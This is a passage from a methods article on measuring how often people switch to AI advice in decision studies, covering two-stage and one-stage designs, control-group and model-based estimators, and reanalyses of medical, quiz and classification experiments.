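- Accuracy with initial disagreement is no longer a weighted average of RAIR and RSR. That average is 58%, but only 30 of the 65 disagreements end in a right answer, or 46%. One of the 30 is a trial on which the participant rejected two wrong answers and found the right one.
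- Agreement with wrong advice is no longer the same as being wrong after wrong advice. The participant matches the aid on 19 of the 40 trials where it is wrong (48%) but gives a wrong final answer on 25 of them (63%).

He and colleagues' logic questions had four options. Their classification lists four patterns of disagreement, and in all of them either the person or the AI is right. One pattern, "negative self-reliance", covers anyone who starts with a wrong answer, sees correct advice and ends with a wrong answer. This includes people who switched to a third option, even though they did not rely on their own initial answer.

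The study's average agreement and switch rates imply that participants initially agreed with the AI about 39% of the time. If errors were independent and evenly spread, participants would have answered about half of the questions correctly on their own, and both they and the AI would have been wrong in about 18% of disagreements. RAIR and RSR would exclude all of those cases.

Trials in which the person and the aid give different wrong answers could reasonably be left out, because choosing either answer is equally bad for accuracy and so neither choice is clearly appropriate. But the person may still have relied on the aid, and one mistake may be more harmful than the other. For example, a wrong diagnosis that leads to more tests can do less damage than one that sends the patient home.

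### Wrong-to-wrong changes in medical studies

Medical studies often report how many diagnoses stayed wrong, but this doesn't show how many changed from one wrong diagnosis to another. Yi and colleagues had doctors read ear images, then read them again three months later with an AI's predictions. They sorted the readings into four groups, including "incorrect to incorrect". Based on the doctors' accuracy, about 467 of the 1,300 first readings and 129 of the second readings were wrong, so this group contains at most about 129 readings. It combines cases where doctors repeated a wrong diagnosis with cases where they replaced it with another wrong one.

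Doctors' first diagnoses differed from the AI's on 499 readings. The second diagnosis matched the AI's on 395 of them, a switch rate of 79%. Professors switched less often (66%) than senior residents (84%) or junior residents (80%). Yi and colleagues classify the other 104 readings as rejections, which could mean keeping the first diagnosis or choosing the third category. Some diagnoses would probably have changed over three months even without advice.

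Right-or-wrong coding has a similar effect in Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*. Radiologists made diagnoses from 500 written descriptions of brain scans, then, after a six-week break, diagnosed the same cases again with a language model's suggestions. The paper counts 362 cases as right both times, 10 as wrong both times and 128 as "altered", 104 for the better and 24 for the worse. "Altered" therefore means that a diagnosis changed from wrong to right or the reverse. In any of the 10 cases that were wrong both times, the radiologist could have switched from one wrong diagnosis to another without the case being counted as altered.

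Kim and colleagues report that trainees revised their leading diagnosis in 41 cases, and that 29 of the new diagnoses were right and 12 wrong. The number of right diagnoses rose from 67 to 84. That gain of 17 equals 29 minus 12, so all 12 wrong revisions must have replaced right diagnoses, and none replaced another wrong one. This would be surprising, because 77 first diagnoses were wrong and the algorithm could suggest many diseases. The count of 41 may include only revisions that changed whether the diagnosis was right.

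The trainees could also list up to three possible diagnoses, and the average number rose from 1.9 to 2.2 after they saw the algorithm's suggestions. Some evidently added a diagnosis without removing one. A switch rate based on the leading diagnosis would not measure this influence.

### Quiz teams with two AI agents

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams of experienced players answered open-ended quiz questions, so the number of possible answers was practically unlimited. The teams agreed on a first answer and then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation. They could keep their answer, take an agent's or give a new one. Over 1,440 decisions, the teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time, while an agent picked at random was right 59% of the time.

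The paper counts any change of answer as a switch, whether or not the new answer came from an agent. It counts a team as having missed help if the team kept a wrong answer when the right one appeared somewhere in an agent's answer or explanation, which happened on 3.9% of 998 decisions. A team that switched from one wrong answer to another would not count as having missed help, even if an agent had offered the right one. The paper also reports that teams adopted an available right answer 94.4% of the time. Wrong-to-wrong changes may explain part of the difference between the remaining 5.6% and the 3.9% counted as missed help.

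The rate was also low because the teams often had no confident answer to give up. They were unsure or had no answer on 820 of the 998 decisions, and they missed help on only 1.1% of these. On the other 178, they were confident in a wrong answer and missed help 16.9% of the time. The rate was highest, at 64.5%, when one agent repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer, although this happened only 31 times.

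Misleading advice led teams to give up a right answer on 1.7% of 666 decisions. The paper's formula restricts this count to decisions where at least one agent was wrong, but its text describes the 1.7% as a share of all right first answers. The text is probably correct, because at least one agent supported the team's right answer on 604 of the 666 decisions. On the other 62, where neither agent supported it, teams gave it up 12.9% of the time, more than seven times the overall rate. The 12.9% is closer to a switch-to-wrong rate.

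These counts are approximate at best. The two denominators add up to 1,664, but they should total no more than 1,440 because a team can't be both right and wrong at first.

Teams switched answers 82% of the time when both agents gave the same right answer, compared with 68% on average and 45% when the agents differed. It is unclear what total these percentages are based on, since the paper elsewhere reports only about 450 switches. The 45% rate doesn't necessarily mean that teams failed to use good advice, because when two agents differ, at least one is usually wrong and the team has to work out which.

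Teams gave a final answer that matched neither agent's on 7.7% of decisions, either by keeping their first answer or by choosing a new one. New answers were sometimes improvements, as teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where they and the agents had all been wrong at first.

### A coding scheme that keeps every outcome

Researchers can prevent moves to a third option by restricting the final choice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers labelled images, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then only keep their first answer or switch to the AI's. But a worker who realises that both answers are wrong cannot correct the mistake.

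If all options stay open, researchers need to record the option itself for the first answer, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer. They can then classify each trial by how it started and where the person ended up. The table shows the right-or-wrong pattern that each outcome would otherwise receive, in the order first answer, advice, final answer:

| Before the advice | Keeps the first answer | Takes the aid's answer | Moves to another option |
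|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | R R R | – | R R W |
| Same wrong answer | W W W | – | W W R or W W W |
| Only the aid right | W R W | W R R | W R W |
| Only the person right | R W R | R W W | R W W |
| Different wrong answers | W W W | W W W | W W R or W W W |

With four or more options, there are 15 possible outcomes, which right-or-wrong coding reduces to eight. Five of the 15 are coded W W W, including a switch from one wrong answer to the aid's different wrong answer. With three options, there are 14 outcomes, because someone who rejects both their own wrong answer and the aid's different wrong answer can only choose the right one. With two options, there are only the original eight.

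In studies with several aids, researchers need to record each aid's answer separately so that they can tell which aid's advice the person took. Open-ended tasks also need a code for a blank first answer, because a person who leaves a blank and then adopts the aid's answer has not given up an answer of their own.

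## Estimating reliance when no initial answer was recorded

In a one-stage study, people answer only after seeing the advice, so researchers can observe whether an answer matches the advice but not whether the person switched to it. They can still estimate how many matches the advice produced if they can estimate how often people would have given the same answer without it. That estimate can come from a control group that works without the advice, from trials in which the same people work without it, or from a statistical model of what each person would have answered.

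One-stage designs match practice in the many workplaces that collect no first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues give another reason to use them, which is that people who commit to a first answer may anchor on it. The two-stage procedure could therefore itself make people less willing to take advice. Tejeda and colleagues add that showing the recommendation immediately simplifies the work and can save time.

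### Whether answering first changes reliance

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings were present. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight made provisional diagnoses, then saw the output and could revise them. The AI gave every finding a confidence score, and a red triangle flagged those scoring 60% or more.

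Final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the one-stage group and 89% in the two-stage group. The difference is statistically significant, but neither figure is much evidence of reliance. The AI flagged only 11% of findings, and every answer on the form defaulted to "no", so a radiologist who clicked nothing would have matched it 89% of the time. When the AI flagged a finding, the one-stage group marked it present 71% of the time and the two-stage group 65%.

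The two-stage group changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses. Of those changes, 65 were switches to the AI's answer, which amounts to about 5% of initial disagreements with the AI. The one-stage group seems to have followed the AI more often without being more selective. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, the one-stage group did slightly better than the two-stage group when the AI was right (96% correct versus 94%) and slightly worse when the AI was wrong (62% versus 66%).

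Other experiments have found smaller differences. In a 2021 study by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton, laypeople predicted whether offenders would be rearrested, and the researchers detected no anchoring effect. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalysed their data and reached a different conclusion. People who answered before seeing the advice performed about as well as those who saw it from the start, but they came closer to the best use they could have made of the advice.

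Tejeda and colleagues found similar accuracy in their one-stage and two-stage experiments with noisy pictures. With help from the three classifiers, people were right on 57%, 62% and 68% of pictures in the one-stage design and 56%, 61% and 65% in the two-stage design. Similar accuracy doesn't establish similar reliance, because extra switches to right answers can be offset by extra switches to wrong ones. The evidence is too mixed to say how much answering first usually matters, but the radiologists' results are a reason not to assume that a switch rate from a two-stage study also applies when advice appears immediately.

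### The control-group estimator

Suppose one group sees the advice and a similar group judges the same cases without it. The researcher compares the second group's answers with the advice they would have received. Their agreement rate estimates the first group's missing initial agreement. If nobody abandons an answer that the aid shares, the researcher can then solve the earlier formula for the agreement rate to find the switch rate. The result is the control-group estimator:

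switch rate = (agreement with advice − agreement without it) ÷ (1 − agreement without it)

In the running example, this is (0.85 − 0.74) ÷ 0.26, or 42%, the same as the direct count of 11 switches in 26 disagreements. The estimate is the share of would-be disagreements that the advice turned into agreements. Calling these "switches" is imprecise, because people in a one-stage study may never have formed an answer of their own.

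If researchers know the correct answers, they can make the same calculation separately for right and wrong advice. The invented participant agrees with right advice 90% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who ignores the aid, so the RAIR is 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 50%. The participant agrees with wrong advice 40% of the time, compared with 20% for someone who ignores the aid, so the switch-to-wrong rate is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 25%. Both rates match those from the two-stage record. With more than two options, the calculation for wrong advice also includes trials where the person would have chosen a different wrong answer, so it no longer gives the switch-to-wrong rate exactly.

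Economists use the same formula to measure persuasion. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate as the share of people who take an action after receiving a message, among those who would not have taken it otherwise. In one of their examples, the effect of watching Fox News on voting Republican, the rate excludes viewers who would have voted Republican anyway, just as a switch rate excludes coincidental agreement. Jun and Lee prove that the formula gives the persuasion rate if the message is randomly assigned, everyone assigned to it receives it, and it never drives anyone away from the action.

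Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, provide data to which the estimator can be applied. They asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. Each participant saw a model's recommendation on some sets of questions and worked alone on others, with the sets assigned at random. The researchers chose questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong. The last column applies the estimator to their results:

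| Task and advice | Agreement without advice | Agreement with advice | Estimated switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, all advice | 50.7% | 84.4% | 68% |
| Animals, right advice | 59.4% | 90.7% | 77% |
| Animals, wrong advice | 42.0% | 78.1% | 62% |
| Crowds, all advice | 50.4% | 77.5% | 55% |
| Crowds, right advice | 72.3% | 90.4% | 65% |
| Crowds, wrong advice | 28.6% | 64.6% | 50% |

People agreed with right advice about 90% of the time in both tasks. But without advice they would have been wrong more often in the animal task, so the estimated RAIR is 77% for that task and 65% for the crowd task. The wrong-advice rows are more worrying because people working alone on the crowd task would have avoided the model's mistake 71% of the time, and the advice overturned about half of those right answers.

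The bail trial in Dane County gives a much lower figure. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it from 69.9% to 75.5%, so the estimator gives 0.056 ÷ 0.301, or 19%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

The two-stage radiologists in the veterinary study can also serve as a rough control group, because they made their provisional diagnoses without help. Those diagnoses matched the AI on about 88.4% of findings. Comparing that figure with the one-stage group's 91% gives an estimated switch rate of 22%, several times the 5% measured directly in the two-stage group. The size of the gap is very uncertain, because with so few radiologists the standard error is about 11 points, and rounding in the published percentages adds several more points of uncertainty.

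### When the groups differ or people ignore the display

A small difference between the groups can change the estimate considerably. If the control group in the running example were less skilled and agreed with the aid on only 70% of trials, the estimated switch rate would be 50%. If the group were more skilled and agreed on 78%, the estimate would be 32%. Random assignment removes systematic differences between the groups, but chance differences can remain.

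The estimator therefore needs much more data than a direct count. With 100 independent trials in each group, the estimate of 42% has a standard error of 17 percentage points. A two-stage study with 100 trials would have a standard error of about 10 points. To match that precision, a researcher would need roughly 300 trials in each group, or six times as many in total as in the two-stage study.

Another problem arises when people can leave the advice unread. Suppose the software puts its recommendation on a separate screen and people open it on 60% of trials. If they switch on 42% of the disagreements they see, agreement rises only from 74% to about 80.6%, and the estimator gives 25%. This is the right answer for a hospital that wants to know what installing the software changed, but it understates how often people switch after reading advice that differs from their own answer. Dividing by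 0.6 restores the 42%, but only if the people who open the screen, and the cases on which they open it, are typical. Jun and Lee show that without such an assumption, the simple formula gives only the lowest rate consistent with the data.

A cutoff in the aid's output can sometimes replace a control group. In the veterinary study, findings that the AI scored at 59% should be much like those it scored at 60%, except that only the latter had a red triangle. The one-stage group marked 48% of findings with scores from 60% to 65% as present, compared with 20% of those from 55% to 59%. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) extends the persuasion rate to cutoffs like this. The rate here is (0.48 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20), or 35%.

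The two-stage group can be used to check this result. They marked 40% of findings as present just above the cutoff and 25% just below it, which gives an estimated rate of 20%. But the study's counts imply that they changed only about 10% of the flagged findings they had first marked as absent. Unless they revised far more often near the cutoff, part of the jump must come from differences between the findings. The 35% for the one-stage group is therefore probably too high as well. Fogliato and colleagues fitted a regression that allows for the gradual rise with AI confidence, and still found a jump of 24 points in the one-stage group and 11 in the two-stage group.

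### When people move away from the aid

The estimator also assumes that nobody abandons an initial answer that matches the aid's. Suppose the invented participant did so on 3 of the 100 trials. Only 71 of the 74 initial matches would remain, so reaching 85 final matches would take 14 switches to the aid's answer. The true switch rate would be 14 ÷ 26, or 54%, but the estimator would still give 42% because the totals would be unchanged.

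| Shared answers abandoned | Switches needed for 85 matches | True switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 42% |
| 1 | 12 | 46% |
| 3 | 14 | 54% |
| 5 | 16 | 62% |
| 15 | 26 | 100% |

Every row is consistent with the totals, so the totals alone show only that the switch rate is at least 42%. *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* similarly concludes that the formula gives a lower bound on persuasion if a message can repel some people as well as attract others.

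Evidence from two-stage studies can narrow the range. Spillner and colleagues found that people dropped an answer the aid had confirmed in 0.68% of cases, which would raise the estimate in the running example only to 45%. The orthopaedists who read spinal X-rays did so on about 5% of trials, which would raise the estimate to 62%. Neither rate necessarily applies to a one-stage study. A researcher who expects some people to distrust the aid strongly, or to avoid an answer because a machine suggested it, shouldn't treat the estimate as an exact switch rate.

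### Ten datasets, two ways of measuring

Berger and colleagues used both direct counts and control groups to analyze ten datasets covering 1,229 people and 3,220 cases. They asked whether AI advice works better than what they call a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and the AI answer independently and a second person decides whenever the two disagree.

| Task | Judgements | AI accuracy | Disagreement before advice | Measure of switching |
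|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews, positive or negative | 4,650 | 84% | 30% | Control group |
| Book reviews, positive or negative | 4,550 | 84% | 22% | Control group |
| Hotel reviews, genuine or fake | 1,600 | 87% | 49% | Control group |
| News headlines, true or false | 9,640 | 52% | 48% | Control group |
| Skin lesions, melanoma or mole | 1,508 | 80% | 33% | Direct count |
| Skin lesions, biopsy or not | 480 | 83% | 35% | Direct count |
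| Colonoscopy videos, experts | 5,040 | 79% | 20% | Direct count |
| Colonoscopy videos, non-experts | 5,544 | 79% | 25% | Direct count |
| Videos, deepfake or real | 3,044 | 78% | 42% | Direct count |
| Offenders, rearrested or not | 5,753 | 67% | 38% | Direct count |

In the last six datasets, the same people had judged the same cases with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues calculated how often each person switched when their initial answer differed from the advice, then averaged these rates. The colonoscopy doctors gave their initial answers at least two weeks before they saw the advice, and some would have changed their diagnosis in that time even without the advice.

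For the first four datasets, the researchers applied the control-group estimator to each case separately. They calculated the acceptance rate as the proportion by which advice reduced disagreement with the AI, relative to the control group. If 40% of the control group disagreed with the AI about a review, and 30% of the group with advice did, the acceptance rate for that review would be 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. They then averaged the rates across cases, separately for right and wrong advice.

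Some cases don't give a usable ratio, and two rules deal with these. If everyone in the control group agreed with the AI, the acceptance rate is set to zero. It is also set to zero if the group with advice moved away from the AI, which the paper identifies by a negative change or a ratio above one. (A ratio above one can't occur if the change is a rise in agreement, because agreement can't exceed 100%.)

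The second rule biases the average upward. The first biases it downward, just as an average switch rate falls when researchers assign a rate of zero to people who never disagreed with the aid.

The second rule raises the average. When the groups are small, agreement differs between them by chance, in either direction. The rule keeps the chance increases and replaces the decreases with zero, so the errors no longer cancel.

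The hotel reviews show how large this bias could be. Each review had only five judgements in the control group, and people working alone were right about half the time. Suppose that five other people see the advice for each review and ignore it completely. On average, half of each group will disagree with the AI, and the true acceptance rate is zero. Applying both rules to every possible combination of the two groups' answers gives an average estimated acceptance rate of 19%.

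The bias depends on the true rate. With the same group sizes and a true rate of 42%, the effects of the two rules nearly cancel and the average is 43%. Such estimates are therefore least reliable when people mostly ignore the advice. The bias would be much smaller for the beer and book reviews, where about 90 people in each group judged every case. Pooling the answers before dividing would avoid most of the bias.

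In the headline dataset, the AI, an early version of ChatGPT, was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and Berger and colleagues followed the original study in coding "unsure" as a wrong answer. At least two thirds of the "wrong advice" in that dataset was therefore not clear advice, and people who kept a right answer in those cases may not have been resisting advice.

### What the combined figures imply

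Across all ten datasets, people and the AI initially disagreed on about a third of cases, and the AI was right in more than half of these. People adopted the AI's opposing advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. With two options, these rates are the RAIR and RSR, respectively.

Berger and colleagues don't report an overall switch rate or final agreement, but both follow approximately from these figures, if nobody abandons a shared answer:

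| Before the advice | Cases in 100 | Switches to the AI | Final answer matches the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 21 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Only the person right | 13 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| All cases | 100 | 9.7 | 75.7 |

People switch to the AI's answer on only 9.7 of 34 disagreements, or about 29%. The final agreement rate of about 76% could make them seem more reliant on the AI than they are, because the advice accounts for only roughly one in eight of the final matches.

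The second person in the hybrid procedure had not seen the AI's answer, but sided with it on 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, twice as often as people who saw the advice and had an opposing answer of their own. The second person was much worse than those people at rejecting the AI's mistakes, doing so only 47% of the time. Because the AI was usually right, the hybrid procedure was still more accurate than showing people the advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

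Berger and colleagues use a model from signal detection theory to separate how much advice people take from how well they tell good advice from bad, and conclude that people fall short on both. Part of the reluctance to take advice may come from the study designs, since people in six of the ten datasets had already answered when the advice appeared. The veterinary radiologists, who had also answered first, hardly ever changed their minds.

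### Reconstructing the missing answer

A control group shows how often people in general would have agreed with the aid. Tejeda and colleagues built a model to estimate each individual's reliance and how it varies with confidence. The model estimates what each person would probably have answered alone, and then how much switching would explain the answers they gave with advice.

The model needs some unaided answers. In the one-stage experiment, each participant sorted 256 pictures, 192 with the AI's suggestions and 64 without. The order was random, so each picture appeared without advice for some people and with advice for others. Participants also rated their confidence as low, medium or high on every trial and saw the correct answer afterwards.

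The model first uses the unaided trials to estimate each person's skill and each picture's difficulty:

log odds of a right answer = picture's sensitivity to skill × person's skill − picture's difficulty

Exam designers use equations like this, known as item-response models, to compare candidates who have answered different questions. The model gives the probability *u* that a particular person would classify a particular picture correctly without help. It assumes that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the 15 wrong categories. It also estimates how confident the person would have been, based on the relationship between their confidence ratings and their accuracy on unaided trials.

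Next, the model assumes that a person whose own answer matches the AI's will keep it. Otherwise they switch to the AI's answer with probability *w*. The chance that the final answer matches the AI is then:

- *u* + (1 − *u*)*w* when the AI is right
- (1 − *u*)/15 + [1 − (1 − *u*)/15]*w* when the AI is wrong

Both apply the agreement-rate formula, initial agreement plus switching, to one person and one picture. If someone has a 60% chance of recognising a picture and a 50% chance of switching, they will match correct advice 80% of the time and incorrect advice about 51% of the time. The model works in reverse, estimating the most plausible values of *w* from the observed matches.

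The model lets *w*, the probability of switching, differ between three levels of the person's confidence, four levels of the AI's confidence and three classifiers. Each participant worked with one classifier, so the model estimates twelve values per person. There are only 16 advised trials on average for each value, so the model assumes that people vary around a group average and pulls uncertain individual estimates towards it.

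Tejeda and colleagues checked the inferred rates against their two-stage experiment, where they could directly count how often people switched when their initial answer differed from the AI's. Both the inferred and observed rates were higher when people were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when the classifier was more accurate. The levels differed somewhat, so the test provides better support for the model's account of when people rely on the AI than for its exact rates. Some of the discrepancy could also reflect a real difference in reliance between the two designs.

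The researchers also hid a tenth of the data at a time and had the model predict it. The predictions followed the main trends but somewhat underestimated how much the AI's help improved accuracy.

Some of the model's assumptions could lead to an estimate of reliance where there is none. One is that people's mistakes are spread evenly over the 15 categories, when a noisy picture of a cat looks more like a dog than an aeroplane. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of recognising a picture, and 60% of their mistakes would be the same wrong category the AI suggests. They will match the AI's mistake 24% of the time without looking at its suggestion. Under the model, coincidence accounts for less than 3%, so the rest would count as reliance on advice, and the estimated switching probability would be about 22%.

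The model also leaves out some uncertainty. Tejeda and colleagues fitted it in two steps, and the second step treats the most likely unaided answers and confidence ratings from the first as if people had given them. The model assumes that reliance stayed constant during the experiment, although participants received feedback after every trial and could learn how good their classifier was.

*Mix and Match* describes a later model that divides people into several types, each with its own way of using AI assistance, instead of assuming that everyone varies around a single average. This could suit a group in which some people nearly always defer to the AI and others hardly ever do, because an average would describe neither type well.

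### Groups, cases and individuals

The methods differ in whose reliance they can measure:

| Data | Group | Single case | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage answers | Direct count of switches | Direct count, if enough people first disagreed | Direct count, imprecise with few disagreements |
| Separate control group | Net effect of the advice; lower bound on switching | Same, with many people per case in both groups | No estimate |
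| Same people with and without advice | Same as a control group | Same as a control group | Lower bound on switching, imprecise |
| Latent model | Estimate for each level of confidence | Varies only with confidence | Estimate drawn towards the group average |

The third row describes experiments that alternate between aided and unaided trials. *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, used this design with 132 people, again with 192 advised and 64 unaided trials each. A researcher could apply the control-group estimator to each person's own results without fitting a model. For someone like the invented participant, the estimate would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points even with 256 trials. That is precise enough to distinguish a person who nearly always defers from one who hardly ever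 does, but not to rank most people reliably.

Hospital and court records often contain only advised decisions. If nobody decided similar cases without the aid, none of the last three methods works, because the data don't show how often people would have matched its advice without seeing it. A hospital could create a comparison by withholding the software's output on a random selection of cases, as the researchers did in the bail trial.

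Even with good data on unaided decisions, a one-stage record can't show whether the advice changed a particular decision. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of being right alone and a 50% chance of switching to the AI's answer when they disagree with it. When the AI is right, their final answer will match it 80% of the time, 60% without any help and 20% because they switched. If the answers match, there is therefore a one in four chance that the advice made the difference. On an easier case, which the person would get right alone 95% of the time, the chance is about 3%.

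## What the switch rate miscounts or leaves out

In a two-stage study, researchers can see when people switch but not why. People sometimes change their minds without advice, and the cases where they disagree with an aid are not typical. The switch rate also leaves out every trial where the aid confirms the first answer, although a confirmation can affect that decision and later ones.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

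Suppose the invented participant would revise 5% of their answers on a second look, with or without advice. With two options, revising an answer that differs from the aid's always produces a match, so about 1.3 of the 26 disagreements would have become matches without the advice. Subtracting these from the 11 switches leaves 9.7, and the switch rate falls from 42% to 37%.

The error matters most when the aid causes few switches. Someone who ignored the aid completely would still have a switch rate of 5%. For the invented participant, spontaneous revision would account for a tenth of the corrected mistakes (0.9 of nine) and a fifth of the right answers given up (0.4 of two).

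The average revision rate may also be too low for trials where the aid disagrees with the participant, which are the only ones that count toward the switch rate. People probably revise more often when they are unsure, and they are more likely to be unsure on these trials. If the participant revised 2.5% of the answers the aid agreed with and 12% of those it disagreed with, the average would still be about 5%, but about three of the 11 switches would be spurious.

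Researchers can also measure these spurious switches with a control group that reconsiders without advice. They take the cases where the control group's first answer differs from the advice it would have received, and calculate how often the final answer matches that advice. Subtracting this rate from the advised group's switch rate gives the effect of the advice.

Two studies had similar comparison groups. In the first experiment of *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022), 194 family physicians each diagnosed two hypothetical patients. They gave an initial diagnosis from a short description, then received more information and gave a final one. For one patient, they also saw a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses before the new information. Physicians changed their initial diagnosis 50% of the time with the list and 46.9% of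 the time without it. The list's estimated effect was only about three percentage points, and the true effect could easily be zero. A study without the comparison might have attributed all of the changes to the list.

Many of these changes were probably responses to the new information, so the 46.9% is not an estimate of spontaneous revision. The experiment also shows a risk in using people as their own controls, which a separate control group avoids. Physicians who saw the list with their first patient changed their diagnoses more often overall, which suggests that the list also influenced how they approached the second patient.

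In *(De)Noise* (2024), people estimated the prices of 30 apartments and later reviewed their estimates. The control group changed its estimates by about $65,000 on average, more than a third of the average change of about $179,000 in the group that changed most. These are numerical revisions rather than switches.

Without a control group, researchers can look at how often people drop answers that the aid has confirmed. Yi and colleagues had clinicians read the same ear images twice, three months apart. In 46 readings, the clinicians changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, and in 33 of those the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis. The paper attributes these changes to the clinicians' own inconsistency over the interval. Going by the paper's other counts, the AI confirmed about 790 correct diagnoses, so the clinicians dropped about 4% of them. In another 14 readings, they switched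 to a diagnosis that neither they nor the AI had first given.

This check is only approximate. Confirmation may discourage people from revising, in which case the rate would be too low to apply to disagreements. People may also drop an answer because of the aid. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) examined six cases in which participants classified something as benign or cancerous, saw the AI agree, and then changed their answer. One participant had probably been distracted, judging by the time taken. Another seemed to distrust the AI, having switched to its answer in only one of seven disagreements. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the oesophagus, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis when the AI's suggestion was also correct. Inconsistency alone doesn't obviously explain that difference.

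### Which cases become disagreements

A person and an aid tend to disagree on cases that are hard for at least one of them. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) compared people's predictions about re-arrest on easy cases, on which most people and two algorithms had agreed, with their predictions on hard ones. Participants were right on 73% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones. Almost two thirds of them agreed with the algorithm on every easy case in the first half of the study, so those cases did not count toward their switch rates.

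The same selection appears in the colonoscopy data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, which come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). Twenty-one endoscopists diagnosed growths in 504 videos and rated their confidence, then repeated the task with an AI's help. The table leaves out first diagnoses that the endoscopists marked as uncertain.

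| Confidence in first diagnosis | Diagnoses | Accuracy | Disagreements with the AI | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 236 | 64% | 64 (27%) | 70% |
| Low | 2,665 | 69% | 577 (22%) | 74% |
| High | 5,263 | 81% | 689 (13%) | 67% |
| Very high | 2,241 | 85% | 194 (9%) | 60% |

Diagnoses made with low or very low confidence were 28% of the total but 42% of the disagreements. In this study, that had little effect on the overall switch rate, because endoscopists switched almost as often when they were confident. Weighting the switch rates at the four confidence levels by each level's share of all diagnoses would lower the overall rate only from 69% to 67%.

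The selection matters more when confidence influences switching more strongly. Suppose everyone switches on 60% of disagreements with the aid when they are unsure of their first answer and on 20% when they are sure. Beginners are unsure in most of their disagreements, while experts are usually sure because many of their disagreements come from the aid's mistakes on cases they know well.

| Group | Disagreements when unsure | Disagreements when sure | Switches | Switch rate |
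|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 30 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Experts | 5 | 15 | 6 | 30% |

The experts appear more resistant to advice, although both groups respond to it in the same way. A better aid could reverse the result. If the aid rarely made mistakes on familiar cases, the experts would disagree with it mostly on hard cases, where they are unsure, and their switch rate would rise.

Yi and colleagues' results show how much the mix of right and wrong advice can affect the switch rate. All of their clinicians saw the same 100 images and the same AI predictions, but the professors disagreed with the AI on 25% of readings and the junior residents on 47%. The professors' switch rate was 14 points below the junior residents', but the paper's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 17–20% of the professors' disagreements, compared with 7–11% of the junior residents'. In disagreements where the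 AI was right, the professors switched 76–79% of the time and the junior residents 82–85%, so the gap shrinks to between three and nine points.

Even that comparison involves cases of unequal difficulty, because an image that misleads a professor is probably harder than one that misleads a beginner. Researchers can compare more similar cases by looking at people who gave the same wrong answer to the same image, or by grouping cases by difficulty. Lu and Yin grouped cases in advance. They had 315 people predict the outcomes of speed dates from a pool of 214 and rate their confidence. The researchers identified 54 dates on which people were usually confident and 52 on which they usually were not, then measured reliance using only low-confidence dates.

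If a study recorded participants' confidence before they saw the advice, researchers can make a similar comparison afterwards. They calculate a switch rate at each level of confidence, then give the levels the same weight in every group. With equal weights, the beginners and experts in the example both have a rate of 40%. The comparison works only if the groups use the confidence scale in the same way. In the colonoscopy study, experts were more accurate than non-experts but reported lower confidence, so an expert and a beginner who both chose "low" may not have been equally unsure.

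Random assignment doesn't remove the problem if the treatment begins before the first answer. A warning about the AI might make people study each case more carefully, so that fewer easy cases become disagreements. The groups' switch rates would then be based on different kinds of cases. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested whether concern about their image made people less willing to follow an AI that they knew to be 85% accurate. Participants could revise an answer only when the AI disagreed with it, and the treatment lowered the rate at which they followed the AI by 4.5 percentage points. A change in the mix of cases is less likely in this study because it found no significant effect on the accuracy or speed of first answers and used a task on which extra effort made little difference. Researchers can avoid the problem by introducing the treatment after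 the first answer, when the design allows.

### Advice that confirms an answer

When software agrees with a doctor, the doctor may stop looking for errors or become more confident. The switch rate, RAIR and RSR don't capture either effect because the doctor's answer stays the same.

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues provide experimental evidence that agreement raises confidence. They controlled how often the algorithm agreed with each participant on ten hard cases by switching between two models of equal accuracy. Participants rated their confidence in their own predictions on a five-point scale. When they received no feedback on the outcomes, those whose algorithm agreed with them on five cases gave ratings 0.38 points higher than those whose algorithm agreed on one. Agreement on nine cases added another 0.17 points, but that increase could have been due to chance. When participants learned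 whether each person had been rearrested, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence.

In the colonoscopy study, the number of diagnoses made with very high confidence rose from 2,241 without the AI to 3,094 with it. Their accuracy also rose, from 85% to 88%, so the extra confidence was not misplaced on the whole. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the videos a second time.

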